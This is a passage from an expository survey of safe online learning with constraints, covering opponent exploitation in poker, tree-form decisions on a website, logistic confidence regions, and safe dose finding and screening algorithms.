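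The proof also compares the agent only with strategies that meet the minimum probabilities. These minimums may cause a total loss of up to order $T/\sqrt{\ln T}$, which is larger than the stated bound for large $T$ but still sublinear. With the small $\eta$ used in the experiments, this loss was probably minor.

The experiments used Kuhn poker with three, five and seven cards and a small version of Leduc poker, which has a second betting round. In each game the agent faced ten randomly generated opponent strategies, with five runs per strategy and between 200,000 and 2 million games per run. The limits on the human's expected utility were $-0.3$ and 0.3. According to the appendix of *Exploiting Opponents under Utility Constraints in Sequential Games*, the agent's best strategies would leave the human with an expected utility between $-0.30$ and $-0.28$, so only the lower limit mattered.

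COX-UCB approached these values and kept the human's utility within the limits. An agent that chose at random from the certified set also stayed within them, but its regret did not grow sublinearly. The approximate variants did about as well as COX-UCB in Kuhn poker and had lower regret in Leduc poker, because the estimates there improved faster than the margins shrank. They also took 3 to 9 milliseconds per game, compared with 11 to 16 for COX-UCB.

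Regret divided by $\sqrt{t \ln t}$ levelled off in these runs, which Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues take as evidence that their bound is tight. That is plausible for the bound's growth rate but not for its size. For three-card Kuhn poker, the bound is about 150 million after 200,000 games, although the utility limits alone would keep regret below 120,000.

### When the human changes her strategy

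Serious games are meant to change how people play, so the assumption of a fixed strategy fits them badly. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues describe the assumption as a first step and leave the case of people who learn to future work.

If $y^*$ changes, the region still describes the average of the human's past behaviour, but the certificate concerns her next game. Suppose the agent in the small game has played 200,000 games and raises with every high card and no low one. Its interval for $y_{CF}$ runs from about 0.28 to 0.32, so the human's expected utility is safely above $-0.75$. She then becomes stubborn and folds to only a quarter of the raises instead of half, which lowers her expected utility to $-0.85$. The old games dominate the estimate, so the strategy keeps passing the test for about 46,000 more games. A longer history would delay the correction further.

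A human who learns to play well would undermine the certificate less. This agent raises only with high cards, so she should fold to every raise, which would increase her expected utility to $-0.4$. She would still be within the limits, but the agent would earn 0.4 coins per game instead of the 0.7 it expects. Using only recent games helps in both cases, provided the agent knows how quickly she can change.

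Without such a bound, no number of past games is enough to certify the next one. Lyu and Xu (2026) prove this in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* for a player who tests strategies in practice games and then selects one for the next game. They compare an opponent who never changes with one who plays the same way for $n$ games and then adapts. The player can't tell the two apart during those $n$ games. If it must rarely select a bad strategy against the second opponent, it must also rarely select a strategy right after those $n$ games against the first, however good the strategy is.

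In one example, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent takes two stones, and the player can respond by taking two, which leaves four. If the opponent then takes two, the player wins, but if he takes one, the player loses. The opponent becomes less likely to make the mistake of taking two the more often he reaches this position, so every practice game that reveals this weakness to the player also helps the opponent correct it.

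In Lyu and Xu's solution, the player uses a private random number to decide when to stop practising, so the opponent cannot time its adaptation to come just before the selection. They assume that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the player keeps using the same strategy, and that the chance of winning starts far enough above a target and falls slowly enough. The number of practice games then has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of selecting a strategy below the target, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 0.5 percent requires ten times as many games. This many games are necessary even if the opponent never adapts, because the player cannot know this in advance. If the rule only had to work against opponents who never adapt, on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ games would be enough, and the same reduction in $\varepsilon$ would less than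 double the number. Their rule makes a single selection, whereas COX-UCB needs a new certificate for every game.

An agent can do more if the opponent's response is a regular function of the agent's move, even if that function is unknown. Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) make this assumption in *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, where the agent moves first. Their algorithm has sublinear regret even if an adversary chooses the sequence of opponents, but this guarantee does not limit the opponent's utility.

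### Protecting the agent's own payoff

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can protect its own payoff without knowing the opponent's strategy, because a minimax strategy guarantees it at least the value of the game in expectation against every opponent. The same strategy also guarantees an upper limit on the human opponent's utility, if that limit is no lower than the value of the game to her. It does not guarantee a lower limit, because she can always play badly and lose more. Of COX-UCB's two limits, therefore, only the lower one requires knowledge of the human.

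Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, call an agent safe if it earns at least the value of the game in expectation over the repeated match, whatever the opponent does. The agent can depart from its minimax strategy to exploit mistakes, but it may risk only what it has already gained from "gifts", which are moves that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against minimax play. These gains resemble the credit that a conservative bandit algorithm accumulates in baseline rounds. The guarantee holds even if the opponent changes strategy, because the agent calculates its risk against the worst the opponent could do.

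*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* bases its safety guarantee on a set of strategies that contains the opponent's strategy with high probability. The agent's expected payoff is then above the minimax payoff with high probability. COX-UCB uses the same kind of set to protect the human's payoff rather than the agent's.

Ganzfried and Sandholm do not prove how much their agent gains from a weak opponent. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, prove such a guarantee for symmetric zero-sum games, even if the agent sees only its own payoff. Their algorithm starts close to the minimax strategy and doubles the weight on a learning method whenever the minimax strategy seems to do badly. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected total loss over $T$ rounds is at most 1 for any $T$, while the regret against the best fixed strategy is of order $\sqrt{T}$,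 up to logarithmic factors. The result for simultaneous moves requires a minimax strategy that uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the minimax strategy leaves out some actions, the agent can still limit its loss by ignoring them, but it may miss ways to exploit the opponent.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe an agent that uses observed action frequencies to exploit its opponent, but certifies its safety without relying on them. The agent uses confidence intervals that are valid at all times to find where the opponent departs from equilibrium play, and then computes a strategy to exploit this. These intervals assume that the opponent's strategy is fixed. Before playing its own strategy, however, the agent searches the whole game tree for the most that any opponent could win against it, and plays it only if this worst-case loss is within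 a budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore make the agent miss profits, but it cannot push the expected loss above the budget.

In Leduc poker with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent gained 0.21 chips per hand on average against 24 fixed opponents, compared with 1.17 for an agent that knew their strategies. Much of the difference came from slow learning. Of 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, the agent found exploitable behaviour in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

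Li and Huang also tested the agent against an opponent that first played badly, to lure the agent into exploiting it, and then switched to the best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

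## Decision trees in which only the final outcome is observed

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, by Bernasconi and colleagues, describes an agent that moves through a tree of its own decisions and random events. The agent sees the events that its later choices may depend on, but observes the outcome only at the end of the round, as one random utility and one random cost. The paper gives two applications, opponent exploitation and web link selection. In the games above, the agent knew the rules and had to learn only how its opponent played, but an agent that leads a website's visitors from link to link doesn't know in advance what they will do, how much they will spend or how much a page will annoy them.

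### Probabilities and payoffs in one number

Suppose a website shows each visitor either link L, which leads to a page with an advertisement, or link R, which leads to a page without one. An outside network supplies a video in a quarter of the visits to L and a banner in the rest. The cost is an annoyance score between 0 and 1 that visitors give as they leave. It averages 0.8 after a video and 0.2 after a banner, and the site knows that it averages 0.1 for R. If the site shows L with probability $q$, the expected annoyance is

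$$q \left( \tfrac14 \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.2 \right) + (1 - q) \cdot 0.1 = 0.35\, q + 0.1\, (1 - q) .$$

The site has no influence on how often the network sends a video, so it can treat 0.35 as a single unknown coefficient.

Now let the site make a second decision. When a video arrives, it can play the video or replace it with a still image, which lowers the average annoyance from 0.8 to 0.4. In the sequence form, the strategy has entries $x_L$ and $x_R$ for the first decision, and $x_{LP}$ and $x_{LS}$ for showing L and then playing the video or using the still image. They satisfy $x_L + x_R = 1$ and $x_{LP} + x_{LS} = x_L$. The expected annoyance is

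$$\langle c^*, x \rangle = 0.15\, x_L + 0.2\, x_{LP} + 0.1\, x_{LS} + 0.1\, x_R .$$

The 0.2 is the probability of a video, 1/4, times the average annoyance, 0.8. The 0.15 is the probability of a banner times 0.2. If the site shows L with probability 0.9 and plays half of the videos, then $x_{LP} = x_{LS} = 0.45$ and the expected annoyance is 0.28.

The same works in any tree where the agent remembers its own moves and observations. For a sequence $\sigma$ of the agent's actions, the cost parameter is

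$$c^*(\sigma) = \sum_{z:\ \sigma(z) = \sigma} p(z)\, \bar c(z) ,$$

where the sum covers all endings $z$ at which the agent has taken exactly the actions in $\sigma$. The number $p(z)$ is the probability that the random events lead to $z$ if the agent plays towards it, and $\bar c(z)$ is the average cost there. The utility parameter has the same form.

The agent needs only these products to certify a strategy, but relying on them alone can waste information. Suppose every video causes an annoyance of exactly 0.8 and every banner exactly 0.2. A site that knows how often videos arrive can calculate the average annoyance of 0.35 after seeing one of each. A site that averages the final scores still has a standard error of about 0.02 after 150 visits to L, because the share of videos among those visits is random.

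### A region from final scores

The final scores meet the conditions for the least-squares region. Each score is $\langle c^*, x_t \rangle$ plus noise, which includes the visitor's mood, the network's choice and the site's random draws. The noise has mean zero given the past, and since scores lie between 0 and 1, a noise scale of $R = 0.5$ is large enough. But a regression on $x_t$ alone does not use the information about which link the visitor saw.

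An estimator that keeps track of the path can do better. Pocelli (2025), in *Learning in Constrained Tree-Form Sequential Decision problems*, uses one for an agent that gets scores during the round, and it also suits final scores. Before each visit, the site draws a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Let $N_t(\sigma)$ be the number of visits so far whose plan included $\sigma$. The estimate is

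$$\hat c_t(\sigma) = \frac{1}{N_t(\sigma)} \sum_{s} z_s ,$$

where the sum covers only those of the $N_t(\sigma)$ visits in which the site ended up taking exactly the actions in $\sigma$.

Suppose the site planned to show L and play any video in 100 visits. Videos arrived in 25 of them, with scores that add up to 20, so the estimate for this sequence is $20/100 = 0.2$. The other 75 visits count as zeros, so the estimate accounts for the probability that a video arrives. The scores from those 75 visits add up to 15, which gives an estimate of $15/100 = 0.15$ for L followed by a banner. Visits in which the site planned to use still images can also be used for this second estimate, because the two plans differ only when a video arrives.

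With $K$ coefficients to estimate over $T$ rounds, Pocelli's margins are of order

$$w_t(\sigma) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(TK/\delta)}{N_t(\sigma)}} .$$

The region is then a box with one interval for each coefficient. No entry of a sequence-form strategy is negative, so its largest cost occurs when every coefficient is at the upper end of its interval:

$$\sum_\sigma x(\sigma) \left( \hat c_t(\sigma) + w_t(\sigma) \right) \le \gamma .$$

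This safety condition is one linear inequality. If the agent also sets each utility coefficient to the upper end of its interval, a single linear program finds the certified strategy with the highest upper bound on utility. The box formed by these intervals may be larger than an ellipsoid built from the same data, but it avoids the hard search that optimism about utility otherwise requires.

### What an uncertain coefficient costs

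Go back to the site's first version, in which it plays every video, and let the limit be 0.3. The true coefficients allow L with probability 0.8. If the site's region only bounds the average annoyance of L by 0.45, it has to satisfy

$$0.45\, q + 0.1\, (1 - q) \le 0.3 ,$$

so it can show L with a probability of at most about 0.57. If L earns 1 cent per visit on average and R earns nothing, the uncertainty costs the site 0.23 cents per visit.

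Before the site has any data, the only known limit on scores is their maximum of 1, which allows L with probability 0.22. For a single coefficient checked once with a 5 percent risk of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.10 after 150 visits to L and 0.01 after 15,000. If the estimate is 0.35 both times, the permitted probability rises to 0.57 and then to 0.77. A guarantee that covers all rounds needs somewhat more data.

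In a tree, an agent can also explore by changing what it does after a rare event. Suppose the site's baseline is to show everyone L with still images, which it knows has an expected annoyance of 0.25. Videos arrive in a quarter of the visits, and playing them raises the average annoyance in those visits from 0.4 to at most 1, so playing all of them adds at most 0.15 to the expected annoyance. The slack is 0.05, so the site can play one video in three from the start.

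The slack allows 0.05 points of annoyance per visit on average, and each played video could use up 0.6, so the site can play a video in one visit in twelve. If videos arrived in only one visit in twelve and the slack were the same, the site could play every one, but it would not learn any faster because it would play videos no more often.

### A baseline exactly on the limit

The impossibility result of Bernasconi and colleagues is that a hard constraint forces linear regret when the known baseline lies exactly on the limit. Two possible versions of the website show why.

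Suppose R causes an average annoyance of exactly 0.3, the limit, and still earns nothing. L earns 1 cent, and its average annoyance is either 0.25 or 0.35. If it is 0.35, any positive probability of showing L breaks the limit, so a site that meets the hard constraint must, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, never give L a positive probability.

But as long as the site has shown only R, its data are the same in both versions. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it also never shows L in the version where L causes an annoyance of 0.25. In that version L is safe and the best choice, so the site loses 1 cent on every visit.

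More visits to R do not help because they give no information about L. The existence of a strictly safe strategy is not enough either. In the favourable version, L has a slack of 0.05, but the only way to find this out is to try L.

The impossibility result depends on a complete ban on exceeding the limit, even by a tiny amount. In the unfavourable version, showing L with probability 0.001 would exceed the limit by only 0.00005. If the site were allowed to exceed the limit by 0.001, it would in effect have a slack of 0.001. It could then show L to about one visitor in 700 from the start, even if L's annoyance might be as high as 1, but it would still learn very slowly.

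### How much slack helps

If the agent knows a baseline with slack $\lambda$, Bernasconi and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\lambda$ under a hard constraint and show that their bounds are tight.

To see where this rate comes from, let R have an average annoyance of $0.3 - \lambda$ and earn nothing, and let L earn 1 cent with an average annoyance of exactly 0.3. The best strategy is to show L to everyone. After $n$ visits to L, however, the site cannot rule out an average annoyance of $0.3 + w$, where $w$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. It can then show L with probability

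$$q = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + w} ,$$

which loses about $w/\lambda$ cents per visit when $w$ is small compared with $\lambda$. Over $T$ visits, these losses add up to order $\sqrt{T}/\lambda$.

A better algorithm could reduce the constant but not avoid this kind of loss. To see why, suppose that on a second site the average annoyance of L is $0.3 + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.4/\sqrt{T}$, and that every visitor's score on either site is 0 or 1. Even $T$ scores are too few to tell the two sites apart reliably. On the second site, a safe strategy shows L with probability at most $\lambda/(\lambda + \varepsilon)$. An algorithm that stays safe there with probability 95 percent must, with probability at least one half, also keep to this limit in every round on the first site.

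For a million visits, this unavoidable loss is about 2,000 cents with a slack of 0.2 and nearly 20,000 cents with a slack of 0.02. Once $\lambda$ is smaller than about $1/\sqrt{T}$, the argument gives a loss proportional to $T$, as it does when the slack is zero.

### Allowing violations for a while

Under a soft constraint, Bernasconi and colleagues keep both regret and total violation at order $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the slack of a known strategy.

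Doubly optimistic play can also achieve this in a tree. Suppose again that the average annoyance is 0.1 for R and 0.35 for L. If the estimate for L stays at 0.35, the site shows L to everyone until the lower end of L's interval reaches the limit. This takes about 600 visits, and the total violation by then is 30 points.

From then on, the site sometimes shows R. After 15,000 visits to L, the lower end is 0.34, so the site shows L with probability 0.83, and the expected annoyance is 0.308. The excess shrinks in proportion to the margin, so its total over $T$ visits is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

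Regret grows at the same rate as it does without any constraint. *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm, 2021) gives an algorithm for unconstrained trees whose expected regret against any fixed strategy is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Each update takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Because the environment may react to the agent, the algorithm does not rely on a fixed parameter and instead uses an estimator of the losses that is unbiased in each round. An unbiased estimator is enough to control expected regret, but not to certify that a strategy is safe.

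### Treating the opponent as chance

An opponent with a fixed strategy is just another source of random events, so opponent exploitation fits the same model. In the small card game of the previous section, write $x_{hS}$ and $x_{hR}$ for the probabilities that the agent stops or raises with a high card, and $x_{lS}$ and $x_{lR}$ for a low one. The human's expected utility is then

$$-0.4 - 0.6\, x_{hS} - 0.9\, x_{hR} + 0.6\, x_{lS} + 0.3\, x_{lR} .$$

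Each coefficient combines the chance of the card, the probabilities of the human's moves and the stakes. If the agent always raises with a high card and never with a low one, the formula gives $-0.7$, as before.

An agent can learn these five numbers from final payoffs without knowing the rules or analysing the human's moves, but it needs more games. The coefficients $-0.9$ and $0.3$ both depend on how often the human folds after a raise. COX-UCB counts these folds, so it learns something about both coefficients when it raises with either card. An agent that uses only final payoffs has to learn the two separately, and it has to raise with low cards to find out what happens when it does.

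Like COX-UCB, such an agent still needs earlier games with similar players if it must keep the human's expected utility above $-0.75$ from the start.

Bernasconi and colleagues tested their algorithms for opponent exploitation on a standard testbed of games. Agents in these games normally see at least some of the moves, so they don't have to ignore them. On a website or in a machine whose inner workings nobody has modelled, an agent may be able to observe only the final scores.

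### Scores during the round

Pocelli changes the feedback so that the agent observes a utility and a cost after every action. The agent still fixes its strategy before the round, and the limits still apply to the round's total expected cost.

Pocelli notes that such an agent can always add up its scores and behave as if it had seen only the total at the end. Conversely, an agent that sees only a final score can assign all of it to its last action and zero to the earlier ones. With perfect recall, the last action and the agent's observations identify all its earlier actions, so this assignment doesn't change the expected total of any strategy. An algorithm for one kind of feedback therefore works with the other after rescaling, and the growth rate in $T$ need not change.

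What can improve is the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose L leads to a page on which the site chooses one of ten advertisements at random, and it makes 1,000 such visits, 100 for each advertisement. Let the annoyance from the page have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the annoyance from the advertisement one of 0.1, independently of each other. With only total scores, the standard error for the page together with one advertisement is

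$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.01}{100}} \approx 0.032 .$$

If visitors rate the page and the advertisement separately, the site can estimate the annoyance from the page from all 1,000 visits, which reduces the standard error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{1000} + \frac{0.01}{100}} \approx 0.014 .$$

The gain from separate scores is large here because the advertisements share a first step that causes most of the variation. It would be much smaller if every path had its own first step.

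Pocelli's main aim, however, is faster computation under a soft constraint. The algorithm, CPD-FTRL, replaces the linear program with a penalty. After each round, it compares an optimistic estimate of the current strategy's cost with each limit. The penalty rate is zero if the estimate is within the limit and $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $H$ is the number of actions in a round and $\rho$ depends on the problem. The algorithm subtracts the penalised costs from the utilities, rescales the result, and passes it to an existing learning method for games.

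A penalty of this size is large enough if $\rho$ is the slack of some strictly safe strategy. Suppose another strategy exceeds a limit by $v$. Mixing the two, with weight $v/(v + \rho)$ on the strictly safe one, gives a safe strategy, which can be no better than the best safe strategy. Since the utility of a round is at most $H$, the violation gains at most $Hv/\rho$, which is less than the penalty. In the website example, $H = 1$, R has a slack of 0.2 and the penalty is 10 cents per point of excess annoyance. Showing L to everyone earns 1 cent and incurs a penalty of 0.5 cents. This leaves 0.5 cents, less than the 0.8 cents of the best safe strategy.

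With high probability, CPD-FTRL keeps both regret and violation at order $\sqrt{T}$, counting only the positive part of each in every round. Pocelli calls these guarantees comparable to those of Bernasconi and colleagues. CPD-FTRL's guarantees seem weaker in one respect, since the bounds contain a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ and the algorithm requires $\rho$ as an input, whereas the earlier bounds for soft constraints do not depend on the slack of a known strategy.

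Each update takes time proportional to $H$ times the number of actions at a decision, which can be much faster than solving a linear program over the whole tree. With ten successive choices among ten links, an update takes on the order of 100 steps, while the linear program would have more than ten billion variables. Pocelli has not yet tested CPD-FTRL in practice and suggests card games as a benchmark.

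The impossibility result for a hard constraint without slack still holds if the learner sees scores during the round. A site that has never shown L has no scores for it, whether visitors rate every page or give one rating at the end.

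## Yes-or-no feedback

Often the doctor has no toxicity score and learns only whether a patient had a toxic reaction. How much she can learn from such answers depends mainly on how the probability of a reaction varies with the strategy.

### When the probability is linear

Let $z_t$ be 1 if the patient in round $t$ has a reaction and 0 otherwise, and suppose a reaction has probability $\langle c^*, x_t \rangle$. The expected cost is then the probability of a reaction, and $\gamma$ is a limit on that probability. The answers lie between 0 and 1, like the website's annoyance scores, so a noise scale of $R = 1/2$ is large enough. The doctor can therefore use the least-squares region and the safety test unchanged.

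The probability is exactly linear if the strategy is a lottery over treatments, like the website's random choice between two links. For doses, a linear probability can only be an approximation over a narrow range. If one unit of a drug causes reactions in 30 percent of patients, linearity would imply that four units cause them in 120 percent, which is impossible.

Setting $R = 1/2$ is too cautious when reactions are rare. An answer that is "yes" with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so when $p = 0.01$ its standard deviation is about 0.1, a fifth of the assumed $R$.

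### The logistic model

The logistic model keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 by passing the inner product through an S-shaped curve:

$$\Pr(z_t = 1 \mid x_t) = \mu(\langle c^*, x_t \rangle), \qquad \mu(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}} .$$

The number $u$ is the log-odds of a reaction. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and about $-4.6$ at 0.01. One entry of $x_t$ usually equals 1 for every patient, because otherwise the model would give a patient who receives no drug a 50 percent risk.

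Since the curve always rises, a limit $p_{\max}$ on the probability is also a linear limit on the log-odds:

$$\langle c^*, x \rangle \le \ln \frac{p_{\max}}{1 - p_{\max}} .$$

The worst-case test therefore works as before once the doctor has a region for $c^*$.

Least squares does not give her that region, since the answers are not linear in $c^*$. She instead estimates the parameter by maximum likelihood, usually with the same kind of penalty as in ridge regression:

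$$\hat c_t = \arg\max_c \ \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big[ z_s \ln \mu(\langle c, x_s \rangle) + (1 - z_s) \ln\big(1 - \mu(\langle c, x_s \rangle)\big) \Big] - \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert c \rVert^2 .$$

This has no closed formula, but the function has a single peak, which standard software finds easily.

In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020), Faury, Abeille and colleagues build a region around this estimate from

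$$g_t(c) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(\langle c, x_s \rangle)\, x_s + \lambda c, \qquad H_t(c) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu'(\langle c, x_s \rangle)\, x_s x_s^\top + \lambda I .$$

The region contains every permitted $c$ with

$$\lVert g_t(c) - g_t(\hat c_t) \rVert_{H_t(c)^{-1}} \le \beta_t .$$

At the maximum, $g_t(\hat c_t)$ equals $\sum_s z_s x_s$, so apart from the penalty, the left-hand side compares the reactions expected under $c$ with those that occurred. The matrix $H_t(c)$ serves as the design matrix but weights each patient by the slope of the curve, $\mu' = \mu(1 - \mu)$, which is also the variance of the answer. Because the weights depend on $c$, the region is not an ellipsoid.

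### Why the region widens where the curve is flat

The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.01, so a patient with a 1 percent risk adds about a twenty-fifth as much to $H_t$ as one with a 50 percent risk. Where the curve is flat, a large change in the log-odds hardly changes how many reactions the doctor should expect.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients receive the same dose, and the only unknown is the log-odds at that dose, which lie between $-8$ and 8. With $\delta = 0.05$, the likelihood-ratio region of Lee and colleagues contains all values whose log-likelihood is within about 13.7 of the maximum.

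| Reactions among 1,000 patients | Slope at the estimate | Region for the log-odds | Region for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | −0.33 to 0.33 | 42% to 58% |
| 10 | 0.0099 | −6.86 to −3.28 | 0.1% to 3.6% |

With 10 reactions, the region for the log-odds is more than five times as wide as with 500. It also extends further below the estimate than above it, because the curve is even flatter below. But the region for the probability is narrower, so rare reactions would be an advantage if the doctor only wanted to keep using this dose.

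They become a problem when she wants to certify a higher dose. Suppose the original dose was one unit, each unit adds the same amount to the log-odds, and patients without the drug are known to have log-odds of $-6$, a risk of 0.25 percent. Her estimate of the risk at two units is 4 percent, but the region allows up to 36 percent. If the limit is 10 percent, she can certify up to 1.4 units, whereas she would certify 2.7 from the estimate alone.

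If the estimate is right, a patient on 2.7 units would provide about 67 times as much information about the drug's effect as a patient on 1 unit. But the doctor can't give that dose until she has certified it as safe. She can raise the dose gradually, learning faster as reactions become more common. If the limit were 1 percent, every safe dose would lie on the flat part of the curve, and learning would stay slow.

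Earlier methods made this worse by using the flattest part of the curve for every patient. They multiplied the radius of an ordinary ellipsoid by $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\mu'$ over all permitted strategies and parameters. Faury and colleagues give the example of online advertisements with a click probability of 0.001, for which $\kappa$ is about 1,000. They replace the fixed noise scale in the gambler's argument with the variance in each round, which requires a limit on the size of the bets. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound of their better algorithm is of order $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^2$ instead of $\kappa d \sqrt{T}$. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) uses their confidence bound, together with a 2021 version based on the likelihood.

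Lee and colleagues also give an ellipsoid for the logistic model, with the slopes evaluated at the estimate. A simple formula gives the largest log-odds in the ellipsoid, but its squared radius contains a factor of $2(1 + S)$. In the example with 10 reactions, the ellipsoid's upper limit for the risk would be about 60 percent instead of 3.6 percent, so the more exact region is well worth the extra computation.

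### Dose finding

A phase I trial looks for a suitable dose of a new drug in a small number of patients. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, treat it as a bandit problem with two yes-or-no answers per patient: whether the drug worked and whether it was toxic. They make no assumption about how efficacy depends on the dose. For toxicity they use a model from 1990,

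$$p_k(a) = \left( \frac{\tanh d_k + 1}{2} \right)^a ,$$

where $d_k$ is the $k$-th dose on a suitable scale. The parameter $a$ is the same for all doses, so each patient provides information about every dose. A larger $a$ means lower toxicity.

Their algorithm, SEEDA, first tries every dose once. It then estimates $a$ and admits each dose with

$$p_k(\hat a_t + \alpha_t) \le \gamma ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a margin of error. Among the admitted doses, it picks the one with the highest optimistic efficacy.

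Shen and colleagues say the admitted doses satisfy the limit with high confidence, but the formula uses an optimistic estimate of toxicity. Suppose the limit is 35 percent, the fraction in brackets is 0.5 for some dose, $\hat a_t = 1.2$ and $\alpha_t = 0.4$. The dose has an estimated toxicity of 44 percent, yet SEEDA admits it because $0.5^{1.6}$ is 0.33. A worst-case test would subtract the margin from $\hat a_t$ and get 57 percent. This reading fits their two lemmas, which show that SEEDA rarely excludes a safe dose and that it excludes unsafe doses once it has treated enough patients.

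SEEDA guarantees that, with high probability, the average toxicity over the whole trial exceeds the limit by at most a small tolerance. The expected number of patients on unsafe doses also stays below a constant, however long the trial runs.

In the main simulation, 900 patients in groups of three could receive one of six doses, with toxicities of 1, 5, 15, 20, 45 and 60 percent. The toxicity limit was 35 percent. The third and fourth doses were equally effective, and both were under the limit. SEEDA recommended one of these two in 94.6 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. A variant of SEEDA that assumes efficacy rises and then levels off chose the third dose, the less toxic of the two, in 86.6 percent of trials.

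SEEDA gave one of the two unsafe doses to 17 percent of patients, or about 155 per trial. The continual reassessment method, a standard design that looks for the highest tolerable dose, gave them to 63 percent. A limit on average toxicity protects individual patients very little here. SEEDA's average was about 20 percent, well within the limit. By the same calculation, a bandit method that ignored toxicity while choosing doses would have averaged 32 percent, also within the limit, although it gave 45 percent of its patients an unsafe dose.

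Shen and colleagues also ran simulations with efficacy curves fitted to two real data sets, but had to invent the toxicities. SEEDA gave each unsafe dose to only 0.33 percent of patients, or one group in 300, which the initial round of trying every dose already accounts for. In one simulation the highest dose had a toxicity of 95 percent, so a doctor would hardly accept that initial round. The later *ESCADA* (2021) also considers differences between patients when allocating doses safely.

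### Paying to see the answer

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies medical screening, where a clinic sees each patient's symptoms $x_t$ and either pays for a test or predicts whether the patient is sick. A test reveals the truth, but if the clinic only predicts, it never finds out whether it was right. The probability of sickness follows a logistic model with an unknown parameter $\theta^*$, and patients are independent draws from an unknown distribution.

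The clinic wants to use few tests while keeping its share of wrong predictions below $\alpha$ at all times:

$$\Pr\left( \frac{1}{t} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_s \ne y_s\} \le \alpha \ \text{ for all } t \le T \right) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Here $y_s$ is the patient's true state and $\hat y_s$ is the clinic's answer. As in conservative bandits, testing patients increases the clinic's allowance for later mistakes.

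If the clinic knew the model and the distribution of patients, and had to meet the limit only on average, it would test the patients whose log-odds are closest to zero. Predictions for them are the least reliable, so each test prevents the most errors. The clinic would test everyone with $|\langle \theta^*, x \rangle| \le \tau^*$ for a suitable threshold $\tau^*$. These patients make up a share $p^*$ of the total.

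The algorithm of Baharav and colleagues, SCOUT, uses the estimated parameter and a wider threshold. It computes the threshold for an error limit below $\alpha$, then adds a further margin for the error in the estimate. With high probability, SCOUT tests every patient whom a clinic with full knowledge would test at that lower error limit. The number of extra tests compared with $p^* T$ is at most of order

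$$\sqrt{\frac{d\, T \log(T/\delta)}{p^* \lambda_0}} ,$$

where $\lambda_0 > 0$ measures how well the patients near the threshold cover all directions. The extra tests thus become a vanishing share of all patients.

The tested patients are not representative, since SCOUT picks the doubtful cases. The region for $\theta^*$ is still valid, because the choice depends only on the recorded symptoms and on earlier data. Among patients with the same symptoms, tested and untested patients are equally likely to be sick. This would fail if patients could ask for a test because of something the clinic does not record. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms are sick, and the sick ones ask for a test twice as often as the healthy ones. Two thirds of those tested would then be sick, and more tests would make the region shrink around the wrong parameter.

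SCOUT must also estimate how common each kind of patient is, which it cannot do from tested patients alone. It uses the symptoms of every second patient, tested or not, for this estimate, and estimates $\theta^*$ from the test results among the remaining patients. $p^*$ must be positive for the region to keep shrinking in every direction. The doubtful cases then include patients with every combination of mild symptoms.

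The assumptions exclude the flat part of the curve, because the parameter $\theta^*$ has length 1 and symptom vectors have length at most 1, so every patient's probability of being sick lies between 27 and 73 percent. Even the safest prediction is wrong 27 percent of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ the clinic can leave at most about 19 percent of its patients untested in the long run. A disease that affects one patient in a hundred does not fit this model. Baharav and colleagues suggest using Lee and colleagues' confidence region to cover a wider range of probabilities.

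The constants in the proof are also very conservative. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ and two symptoms, SCOUT would have to test all of the first 50 million patients. In simulations with two and eight symptoms, a simplified version of SCOUT tested patients less often over time, and its error rate approached $\alpha$ without exceeding it. The clinic with full knowledge often exceeded $\alpha$ because it met the limit only on average. Baharav and colleagues mention malaria screening as ongoing work in their conference slides.

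### A response that jumps

Suppose a drug causes reactions in 5 percent of patients below some unknown dose and in 40 percent above it. If the doctor fits a line to results from low doses only, she finds that the dose makes no difference, and testing more patients at those doses makes her more confident. The resulting confidence region would certify dangerous doses as safe. A logistic region does not help, because its proof requires a smooth curve of known shape.

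*Thresholded Linear Bandits* (Mehta, Komiyama and colleagues, 2023) studies such jumps for a vendor who can improve several features of a product at a known cost. The probability of a sale rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$ once a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. The vendor does not know the weights, the threshold or either probability. A sale or refusal gives evidence about which side of the threshold the product is on, but not about how far it is from the threshold.

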